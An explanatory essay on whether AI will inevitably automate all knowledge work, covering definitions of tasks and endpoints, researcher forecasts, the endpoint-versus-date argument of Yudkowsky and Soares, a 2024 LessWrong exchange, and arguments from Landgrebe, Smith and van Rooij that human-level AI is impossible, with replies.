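# Is the full automation of knowledge work by AI inevitable?

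## What "full automation" and "inevitable" mean here

The full automation of knowledge work would mean that AI systems do all paid work whose product is information, judgement or communication, and employers no longer pay people to do it. Some AI developers and writers think this is certain to happen and that only the date is open. Others think it is likely but avoidable, or expect people to keep finding paid knowledge work however capable AI becomes. They disagree partly because they use the words differently. "Automation" can mean what a machine could do or what firms have actually handed over to it, and "inevitable" can mean anything from "certain" to "likely unless somebody acts".

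The management writer Peter Drucker introduced the term "knowledge worker" in 1959. Typical examples are accountants, lawyers, programmers, editors and academics, who could do most of their work through a computer. Wiring a house also takes a good deal of knowledge, but it falls outside the definition because its product is a wired house. Many occupations combine knowledge work with physical work. For example, a doctor's letter to a patient is knowledge work, but the physical examination before it is not. Because the definition excludes physical work, full automation in this sense does not require capable robots.

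### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling a bank statement. A job is the set of tasks an employer gives one person, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs.

Researchers often measure automation by the task, partly because good lists of tasks exist. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, contains 18,786 tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used the language model GPT-4 to identify those on which such a model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-4 picked 11,768, or 62.6%. A task counts even if the worker must still spend 90% of the usual time on it, so the figure is not the share of all work that machines can do. It is also GPT-4's estimate of what is possible, which was not tested in a trial.

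A hypothetical accountant in a small practice works forty hours a week. She spends ten hours matching bank entries to ledgers, nine preparing tax filings, six drafting monthly reports and five chasing clients for missing documents. She spends another five advising clients, three deciding how to treat doubtful entries and signing the accounts, and two training a junior colleague. If software completely took over the matching, filings, reports and chasing, it would remove thirty of her forty hours of work.

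Whether her job goes with them depends on things a list of tasks leaves out, such as demand for accounting and any new work the software creates. The same clients now need a quarter of the human time, so one accountant can serve four times as many. If accounting becomes cheaper and demand for it grows fourfold, the practice keeps all its accountants, who spend their weeks on advice, judgement and training, but if demand stays the same, it needs only a quarter of them. The software may also create work. If the clients who used to fill a 40-hour week now need ten hours of human work plus six hours of checking the software's output, an accountant can serve only two and a half times as many clients as before.

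A job can also disappear while some of its tasks remain. The owner of the practice might take over the advice and signatures herself and eliminate the accountant's job. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a model of this by Demirer and colleagues, in which AI carries out runs of neighbouring steps and firms combine the remaining steps into new jobs. In that model, a job's prospects depend on where its tasks fall in the sequence as well as on how well AI can do them.

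Employers seem to expect something like the accountant's case. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) surveyed employers about plans for AI in white-collar work. Respondents expected the most automation in procedural and compliance work, and some, but less, in high-skilled advisory roles. Those who expected more automation were also more likely to expect new tasks, such as quality assurance. These are only expectations, but they show why automating most of an occupation's tasks is so different from automating the whole occupation. Under full automation, the accountant would no longer do the last ten hours of work or the six hours of checking.

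### Capability and deployment

At the capability endpoint, AI systems *can* do every knowledge-work task at least as well and as cheaply as human workers. At the deployment endpoint, AI systems *do* all knowledge work and nobody employs people for it.

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used a definition close to the capability endpoint, though it covered physical work as well. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They also told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with a member of a jury. The deployment endpoint includes such advantages, so people still have knowledge work if clients keep paying for a human adviser because she is human.

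The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 1,714 researchers who answered about every *task* gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that machines could do them all by 2047. For the 774 who answered about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that can do all the tasks in an occupation would seem able to do the occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, and they call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. One of their guesses is that some respondents thought the occupation question was about adoption, despite the instruction.

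Diffusion, the spread of a working technology into everyday use by firms and institutions, lies between the endpoints. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. Both thresholds are well below "all", so the deployment endpoint would still be some way off even after a short gap.

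Another difficulty with "all" is that it includes tasks nobody does yet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor expect people to move to whatever machines do not yet do, including tasks that do not exist today. They conclude that human labour need not become superfluous even if machines one day do everything people do now. Machines could therefore take over every piece of knowledge work on the O*NET list without reaching the deployment endpoint.

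### Whether and when

Let F(*t*) be the probability that an endpoint has arrived by year *t*. As *t* grows, F(*t*) never falls, and it approaches a ceiling between 0 and 100%, which is the probability that the endpoint ever arrives. The timing of the arrival is described by how F(*t*) climbs towards that ceiling. Two forecasters can agree on a 50% chance by 2040 even if one puts the ceiling at 95% and the other at 60%.

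Published forecast dates reveal little about the probability that full automation ever happens. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent and fitted a gamma distribution to them, a standard curve for waiting times. A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so a researcher who thought there was a one-in-five chance of "never" would appear in the results only as someone who expects a long wait. Alexander's forecast also leaves out the chance of "never". He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, but does not divide the remaining 25% between "later" and "never".

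A claim about the ceiling alone is a prediction without a date, so no missed deadline can prove it wrong. Evidence can still count against it, but only by weakening the reasons for believing it.

Policy can delay full automation without changing how likely it is to happen eventually. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development. On that view, a slowdown affects only the timing. But a long delay may also change the eventual likelihood of full automation. It gives other things time to go wrong, which would lower that likelihood, and gives people time to make a catastrophe less likely, which would raise it.

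### Certain, very probable, or the default

"It is certain" means a probability of 100%, or close enough that nobody needs to plan for the alternative. "It is very probable" might mean 90%. "It is the default if nobody intervenes" is a conditional statement, so it gives no overall probability without an estimate of how likely intervention is. To use invented figures, if full automation is 95% likely without intervention, and there is a 40% chance that governments step in and stop it for good, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Someone who accepted those numbers could still sincerely describe full automation as where things are heading.

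The inevitability claim has two versions. *Unconditional inevitability* means that full automation will come whatever people choose. This version usually rests on technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and incentives, rather than choices, determine which technologies a society ends up with. *Conditional inevitability* means that full automation will come if AI development continues and no catastrophe or ban stops it.

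Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, hold the unconditional version. In *The future of AI is already written*, they say that bans and barriers "will only delay the inevitable". But they treat a likelihood as a certainty when they write that AI systems which fully replace workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one can know a technology is coming without knowing the date (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They warn that AI smarter than humans would be lethal. Their claim that it is coming is conditional, because Soares also writes, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, of a "glimmer of hope" that humanity will change course. The claim is also about smarter-than-human AI in general, so readers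 have to infer its consequences for office work.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism and expect change over decades, with more and more human work consisting of specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control. But the abstract of Narayanan's May 2026 seminar (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Arvind Narayanan*, 2026) calls the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously". In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he also allows that people may be unable to keep their lead over AI systems in "some distant future".

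Many economists expect human work to persist because new tasks for people can offset the ones that machines take. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, sets out this reasoning. Tyler Cowen, one of these economists, expects radical change in jobs without mass unemployment, according to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), which describes one of his talks.

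### The five premises

For AI systems to end up doing all knowledge work, five things have to be true.

| Premise | What has to hold | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Machines can, in principle, do every knowledge-work task at least as well as people | Whether |
| Continuation | Companies and states keep developing AI until it gets there | Both: a pause moves the date, a permanent stop changes the outcome |
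| Cost | Machines become cheaper than people at every task | Mostly when; whether, if people stay cheaper at some task for good |
| Permission | Law and customers let machines do the work | Both: slow approval delays the outcome, a lasting demand for humans prevents it |
| Survival | No catastrophe ends the process first | Whether |

Each of the five premises affects whether full automation happens at all, because it will never happen if any one of them never comes true. How fast AI improves, how fast its price falls and how fast firms adopt it affect only the date, provided that each of these changes eventually goes as far as full automation requires.

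Ability does not depend on the date, because either some piece of knowledge work is beyond any possible machine or none is. Survival here covers only catastrophes with no recovery. A war that wrecked chip factories for fifteen years would be an interruption, so it belongs under continuation.

Cost comes closest to being a matter of timing. If a machine can do a task and computing keeps getting cheaper, its price will probably fall below the human wage eventually. But the premise covers "every task", so a low average cost isn't enough. In the accountant's practice, the machine has to be cheaper at the awkward conversation with a client as well as at the ledgers. It might never be cheaper at some task if the energy and hardware always cost more than a wage somebody would accept.

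Permission includes customers' willingness to accept AI as well as the law. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists consumer preferences alongside regulation, relative cost and the quality of the output among the factors that decide how far firms substitute AI for labour. Even if a country repealed every rule that reserves work for people, some customers could still insist on dealing with a person.

The capability endpoint requires ability, continuation, cost and survival, and the deployment endpoint also requires permission. To call full automation conditionally inevitable is to assume continuation, survival and the absence of a ban, and to claim that the rest holds. To call it unconditionally inevitable is to claim that all five premises hold and that no human decision could make any of them fail permanently. How much stronger this second claim is depends on whether the premises tend to hold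 or fail together. Someone can also be confident of one endpoint but not the other. For example, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what smarter-than-human AI would do, the world could reach the capability endpoint and then have no economy left in which to deploy the AI.

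## The argument that the outcome is easier to predict than the date

People who call full automation inevitable without giving a date need a reason to think the outcome is easier to predict than its timing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known reason in the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish "easy calls", which someone with the right background can make confidently, from "hard calls", which nobody can. They consider it an easy call that machines will one day outthink people, but a hard call to say in which year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes their short version in his *Book Review*: "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints."

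Their main rule for finding easy calls is that if physics seems to allow something, somebody will eventually do it. The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. He was right that they were coming, but he could not have known that the first test was six years away.

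Dates are hard to predict. In 2021 the forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. *If Anyone Builds It* also cites a 1903 *New York Times* article whose writer guessed that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. The writer was mocking the whole idea, but his guess, taken literally, was right about the outcome and wrong about the date.

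None of this makes outcomes easy to predict. Somebody who keeps getting the date wrong may also be wrong about the outcome, and physics permits many things nobody has built, such as a mile-high skyscraper. An outcome is easy to predict only if there is some reason many different histories would lead to it.

### Why the lottery ticket and the ice cube are easy

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares use a lottery ticket and an ice cube as examples of easy predictions. In the lottery, nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. If players choose six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 combinations and only one wins the jackpot. The loss is easy to predict because nearly all the combinations lose and each is equally likely to be drawn.

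Yudkowsky had already used the lottery ticket example in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, an essay about what he calls "antipredictions". These are claims that sound specific but only deny that something will fall in one small part of a large space of possibilities. His example is the claim that aliens, if we meet them, will have no sense of humour.

It is unclear which claim about AI and work is the antiprediction, meaning the claim that only denies a narrow, unlikely outcome. "AI progress will stop for good just below human level" covers a small part of the range of possible ability, so denying it looks safe. But "AI will do all knowledge work" is also narrow, because a single surviving human occupation would make it false. In an invented example with 1,000 kinds of knowledge work, each has a 99.9% chance of being fully automated one day. If those chances are independent, the chance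 that all 1,000 are automated is only 37%. If they all depend on one thing, such as whether AI ever matches human general intelligence, the chance stays close to 99.9%.

The second picture is probably nearer the truth for ability, since a single general system could learn most of the tasks. It fits permission less well, because a law that reserves judgments for human judges has little to do with a patient's wish for a human therapist, and either could last after the other disappeared.

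It is easy to predict that the ice cube will melt, for a different reason. Heat flows from hot water into ice wherever the individual molecules go, and the water has more than enough heat to melt the cube. A 20-gram ice cube at 0°C takes about 6.7 kilojoules to melt, and 200 grams of water at 80°C can give up about ten times that before it cools to 0°C. The prediction assumes that nobody puts the glass in a freezer, but stirring the water would change only how long the melting takes.

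Competition is the closest economic equivalent of heat flow. If a machine does a job as well as a person for less money, firms that use it can undercut firms that don't, whatever order they adopt it in. The founders of Mechanize base their claim that full automation is inevitable on this argument. However, competition pushes firms towards whatever makes the most money, and customers' preferences or the law can make a human worker the more profitable choice. The economy might therefore settle at a point where people still do some knowledge work, and nobody can rule that out with a calculation like the one for heat flow.

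Yudkowsky's older chess example has the same difficulty. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Garry Kasparov playing a weaker opponent, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win without predicting his moves, because he knows Kasparov wants to win and thinks he is strong enough to do it. Most employers want to make money, and getting rid of staff is only sometimes the way to do that, so knowing their goal isn't enough to predict full automation.

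Szilard's warning was sound because he understood the mechanism and because one successful project was enough to make it true. The capability endpoint also requires only one developer anywhere to succeed once, whereas the deployment endpoint requires every employer in the world to stop paying people for knowledge work. The history of nuclear weapons shows that these two kinds of prediction can turn out differently. People who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades were wrong, as Quirk's review notes, although they were right about the danger.

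Yudkowsky and Soares admit that even easy calls can fail. Their example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her. Quirk agrees that AI will eventually far exceed human minds, but objects that the comparison with physics suggests the confidence people have in a natural law. The objection is fair, because physicists have seen ice melt many times and can explain why it does, while no economy has yet had machines that can do everything its office workers can.

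### Superintelligence before mass unemployment

Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have claimed that AI will inevitably take over all knowledge work. The nearest remark is from an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, in which Yudkowsky said that AI companies are spending $500 billion on data centres to sell $2,000-a-month subscriptions to employers, not $20-a-month subscriptions to individuals (quoted in holo.mg's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm*, 2025). The remark describes the companies' motive, not their chance of success. Extending the argument about superintelligence to knowledge work requires further steps that Yudkowsky and Soares have not supplied.

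On his blog Jabberwocking, the journalist Kevin Drum argued that true AI will by definition be able to do anything a human brain can do. He concluded that it will also do any new jobs "better and more cheaply than people", and that mass unemployment is the only plausible endpoint short of something like a ban on robotic labour. But the definition covers only ability, so it does not follow that AI will be cheaper at every task or that customers will accept it.

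In 2013 Yudkowsky expected nearly the opposite of what Drum did. His *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) is a dialogue with a questioner who blames AI for the high unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis. Yudkowsky replies with a small model in which a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units produce ten of each. If automation halves the labour in a hot dog, the same workers can make fifteen of each and nobody has to be idle. He adds that farmers fell from 95% of the population to 2% in developed countries without leaving the other 93% out of work.

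The questioner then asks whether AI will inevitably become a problem later, and Yudkowsky answers "Not necessarily." He says mass unemployment would require AI to improve steadily through the range of human ability, leaving more and more people with no job that a machine could not do more cheaply. Asked for his own guess on whether AI will eventually cause mass unemployment, he gives "a moderately strong 'No'".

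He thinks an AI able to do most human labour would also be able to improve itself. Firms are slow to adopt new technology, but that delay would not slow down an AI rewriting its own source code. He therefore expected AI to far surpass human level before moderately capable systems had time to crowd people out of the economy.

So Yudkowsky expected AI to become capable of all knowledge work without being deployed to do it all, or at least without one employer after another replacing its staff. He was not predicting that people would keep their jobs. A hostile superintelligence would leave no labour market, while a friendly one might still lead to AI doing all knowledge work, but through a sudden change in everything rather than millions of hiring decisions.

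Whether he is right depends on whether firms hand over their knowledge work to AI before superintelligence arrives. Suppose that they need fifteen years to do so once AI can do all of it. If superintelligence arrives two years after AI gains that ability, most offices will still employ people. If it arrives twenty-five years after, the firms will already have finished. Scott Alexander gives even odds that the diffusion gap will be less than ten years, so either result is possible.

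The assumption about speed also looks weaker now than it did in 2013. Yudkowsky and Soares's own book describes modern AI as "grown", meaning that developers adjust hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well. Such a system cannot improve itself much by editing its source code. It or its developers would have to run new training, which takes chips, electricity and time. That makes a sudden leap harder, although new training could still be far quicker than persuading every hospital and ministry to reorganise.

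Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on such a leap. In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, he expects that if AI replaced three million American truck drivers, they would find other work. They would be permanently unemployed only if AI beat them at essentially every task with economic value, including caring for people, intricate manual work and interviewing neighbours. He thinks AI that can do the work of successful scientists and engineers might well come earlier, because it would not need some of the motor and social skills. That AI could transform the world, or end it, while everyone was still employable at something.

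Karnofsky's argument is about all work, and it is somewhat weaker for knowledge work alone. Scientists and engineers are knowledge workers, so AI that replaced them would already have automated some of the hardest knowledge work. Most of the jobs he expects to last are physical. The others include interviewing people, providing training data for AI, and work that depends on human contact. Full automation of knowledge work could therefore come soon after world-changing AI, but he gives no reason to think they would arrive at the same time.

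Other people worried about AI disagree with Yudkowsky about the order of events. Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026) that unemployment and extinction are basically one issue and happen together in likely scenarios. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects unemployment to come first. According to Fortune (2025), he told an interviewer that unemployment would reach record levels within five years and spoke of a rate of 99%, but he expects people to keep jobs where the customer would rather have a human.

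The more confident someone is that superintelligence would be fatal and would come soon after human-level AI, the less they should expect employers ever to finish handing knowledge work over to AI.

### The 2024 exchange on LessWrong

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim of inevitability is conditional. They write that they do not know when the world ends "if people and countries change nothing" about how they handle AI, and they want governments to change a great deal. Duleba (2024) states in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. A prediction that assumes people change nothing cannot support the claim that human decisions make no difference.

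Duleba's post on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, started an argument about whether endpoints are easier to predict. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, complained in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's researchers rarely predicted anything that would happen before the disaster, so nobody could check their theory. Yudkowsky answered such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this "a cop-out" because it seemed to reverse the usual pattern in forecasting without a good reason.

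Another commenter replied that the idea was standard, since scientists can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 but nobody can predict the weather two months ahead. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as one reply pointed out, weather is a single event and climate is an average. The proper comparison is between the climate in 2040 and in 2100, and another commenter noted that people who predict the climate of 2100 almost always make predictions for 2040 and 2070 too. Likewise, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky before it hits.

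Climate projections also depend on an understanding of what drives the climate. RealClimate (2024), a blog by climate scientists, explains why machine learning has worked for weather but cannot simply do the same for climate. Weather forecasters have 45 years of predictions to learn from, and new forecasts mostly resemble old ones. The climate of 2100 is outside the record, so a model that leaves out the drivers cannot predict what happens when they change. An economy with human-level AI is also outside the record. Forecasting it in the same way would require an equally reliable account of how cost, law and customers' preferences determine whether people or AI do the work.

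The defender of this argument had better examples. The first assumes that the Gulf Stream will collapse before 2095, with 2050 as the median date. On that assumption, its state in 2100 is more than 95% certain, while its state in 2040 is a 60–40 guess. The second is an atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion.

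These examples show that later states are not always harder to predict. If a change is sure to happen and nothing can reverse it, we can be more confident that it will have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. But whether full automation is sure to happen is the question in dispute. An atom's decay has no competing outcome, whereas a ban or a catastrophe could stop AI permanently. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that AI reaches the endpoint and a 1% chance that something permanently rules it out. If those rates stay the same, the probability that AI will have reached the endpoint rises over time toward 5/(5+1), or about 83%, but never exceeds it.

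The same commenter gave the example of chemical reactions, whose final stable state is easy to predict even though the unstable states along the way are hard to observe. Barnett agreed that the endpoint is easy to predict in this case, because chemists have strong theory and evidence that a reaction will settle into equilibrium. But he had seen no compelling argument that AI leads to a particular end state regardless of how people develop it. The ice cube comparison fails if the outcome depends on the path taken. Jakub Kraus makes a related point in Lawfare, where he lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the open questions that the risk of extinction depends on.

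A further comment drew a comparison with flight. Long before anyone had a working machine, Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly, because birds can. Human intelligence likewise shows that intelligence is physically possible, and it would be odd if people had reached its limit. Barnett did not dispute this. He had no disagreement with Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky meant only that superintelligence is possible, that somebody will one day develop it and that they should be careful. He objected to the claim that, without a global pause, the probability of doom this century is above 80%.

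Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, pointed out that observations can raise confidence in a theory only if different observations would have lowered it. So MIRI's researchers could not say both that recent progress in AI had made them more confident and that their theory predicted nothing about the present. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied to Barnett that a theory is untestable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, and that the rival is then equally untestable. Similarly, the view that AI will do all knowledge work and the view that it will do nearly all of it may predict the same things for decades, so events in those decades would not favor either view.

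Barnett has the stronger argument on the main subject of the exchange, human extinction. His opponents showed that some endpoints are easier to predict than the path, but each of their examples has a known reason why different paths lead to the same endpoint, and they gave no such reason for extinction. The two sides hardly disagreed about whether somebody will eventually build superintelligence. Nobody argued that machines would take over all knowledge work.

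Barnett made the same claim a year later with his co-founders at Mechanize. They argue from competition, which is the kind of reason he had asked MIRI to give. But to show that all knowledge work will be automated, their argument has to hold for every task.

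## Whether machines could do all knowledge work in principle

Competition can move a task from people to machines only if a machine can do it. The main argument that machines could do all knowledge work is that the human brain is a physical system that does this work, so another physical system could do it too. The best-known critics of this argument accept that the brain is physical, but argue that people will never work out how to build something that does the same work.

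### The brain as an existence proof

The argument has four steps:

1. Human brains already do every kind of knowledge work that employers pay people for.
2. Brains are physical systems, and their cells obey the same laws as the rest of nature.
3. Some physical systems can therefore do all knowledge work.
4. No known law of nature reserves this ability for living tissue, so a machine could have it too.

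The argument also applies to work that does not exist yet. If people move into new tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they will still do them with their brains, which are physical systems.

Someone who thinks that reasoning depends on an immaterial soul will reject the second step. For everyone else, the fourth step is the least secure, because scientists may not know every relevant law. But very different materials can often carry out the same computation. Brains, computers and even water pipes can all sort, for example, as van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They nevertheless think that building human-level AI is infeasible. Anyone who thinks knowledge work is an exception has to name something that living cells can do and manufactured parts can't, and show that the work needs it.

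Even if all four steps hold, they do not show whether automation would save money, when it would happen, or whether it would happen at all. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the work does not have to use much energy, but a machine that did it might still cost more than the people it replaced. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, and engineers might need ten years or a thousand. They might also never find a workable design, just as Leonardo never built a working aircraft even though he was right that people would fly.

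A stronger version of the argument concerns computers. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computing machine could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, although simulating quantum systems would require a quantum computer. If he is right, a suitable computer could simulate a brain, and the simulated brain could do knowledge work. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and that a simulation needs the right equations and starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the brain's surroundings. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but that is only one way to build a machine that does knowledge work. Landgrebe and Smith also say that their view is compatible with a brain being simulable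 in principle, but they deny that anyone could ever obtain the models needed to do it.

### Complex systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case at length in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which argues that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists, so they do not appeal to anything beyond physics. A computer runs algorithms, they say, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so no amount of computing power can reproduce what a system does without an adequate model of it. They think nobody can obtain such a model of human beings, because people keep changing, depend on their context and constantly exchange energy and information with their surroundings. In their view, mathematics can describe such "complex systems" only partly and for limited purposes.

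The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a process without this property from Ole Peters, who studies the problem in economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large group of players gains 5% a round on average. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, and a player who starts with $100 and has 50 wins and 50 losses ends with about 52 cents. The expected holding after 100 rounds is over $13,000, because a few very lucky players have nearly all the money. The average across players is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them.

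Machine learning also relies on averages, because developers train a system by reducing its average error over a set of examples. A low error reliably predicts how the system will do on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples, which roughly means that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour never meets this condition, so a system that did well in training may fail in use.

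This shows that training does not guarantee success, but not that trained systems must fail. An accountant who qualified twenty years ago had no guarantee that she could handle her first client with cryptocurrency. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people do cope. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and call this ability intelligence.

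The brain is a physical system that can handle an unpredictable world, even though nobody has a complete mathematical model of either. Natural selection produced it by trial and error, without a model. If machines cannot do the same, there must be some reason why engineers can build only what they can model. Landgrebe and Smith answer that training produces models too, and that even huge ones cannot capture a complex system as a whole. But their main reason is still that such models come with no guarantee, and the brain works without one too.

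Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, disputes a different step, the book's assumption that emulating the brain in software is the only route to human-level intelligence. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Many AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation.

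Rapaport also asks why the results need to be perfect. The book calls for self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have never had that, and he thinks an important question is whether the cars would have fewer serious accidents overall. Likewise, AI only has to match people at office work to reach the capability endpoint.

Rapaport also objects that the book rules out only "any known type of mathematical model". Someone may find another type, so in his view Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that human-level AI is impossible in practice with current mathematics. He adds that their own source on complex systems, a textbook, describes such systems as algorithmic.

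In an earlier article, *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compared a computer's version of the mind to a weather forecast, which reproduces the weather only in part. The comparison weakens the case for automating knowledge work less than it may seem to, because a forecast doesn't produce weather, whereas a computer that drafts a tax return produces a real tax return. Landgrebe and Smith also claim that machines will never have a will or consciousness. Even if they are right, AI could still reach the capability endpoint unless some knowledge work can't be done well without a will or consciousness, which would need a separate argument.

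### The intractability proof

Van Rooij and her co-authors, who are mostly cognitive scientists and computer scientists, give an argument closer to a mathematical proof. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and even that a computer might run it quickly. But they claim that nobody can find the right program by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search is intractable.

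A problem of size *n* is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to carry out that many. The proof shows that the learning problem is "NP-hard", and most computer scientists believe that no such problem is tractable.

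Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program only has to choose human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance would, and her method only has to produce such a program some of the time.

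The proof compares her problem with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies strings of ones and zeros, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does meaningfully better than guessing. The task is to say which. Another computer scientist, Shuichi Hirahara, had already shown in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

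1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Give it the strings and answers from the puzzle, as if they were situations and human behaviour.
3. Run it several times and test the best resulting program on fresh examples.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, there is none.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

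In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on those examples. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn every pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can do that.

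If the proof worked, it would also show that computers cannot learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, because the mathematics does not depend on the examples being about people. Computers learned to do that in 2012. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would make it intractable to learn even to tell bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. Chess players, for example, make only legal moves. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, that suited natural images. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that no feasible method has an inductive bias suited to it.

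A defender might look for some part of human behaviour that nobody could learn from examples. For instance, people can follow instructions to scramble a message into something that may look like noise. Guerzhoy replies that people usually follow such instructions with pen and paper, so the examples could include the intermediate steps. Python code probably already exists for most procedures complex enough to cause trouble, and an AI system could run that code instead of working out the procedure from its results.

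The proof allows that a human brain can run the program, so it does not directly rule out the brain. The difficulty is explaining how anyone could acquire the program. Children learn to speak, and some later learn accountancy, from a limited number of examples. If the theorem covered learning human behaviour, it would cover children as well. They succeed because they start with brains suited to what they have to learn.

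Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children inherited this advantage from natural selection, which never had to match a given pattern of behaviour. But AI developers don't have to match one either. Software that replaces an accountant has to get the accounts right, and it can do so in ways no accountant would.

Their case against the word "inevitable" is better. They say that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed must have a tractable search method and a proof that one exists. That is a fair demand of someone who claims certainty, but it is too strict for someone who says only that full automation is very probable, since good evidence would be enough. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable, and he does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable.

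### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

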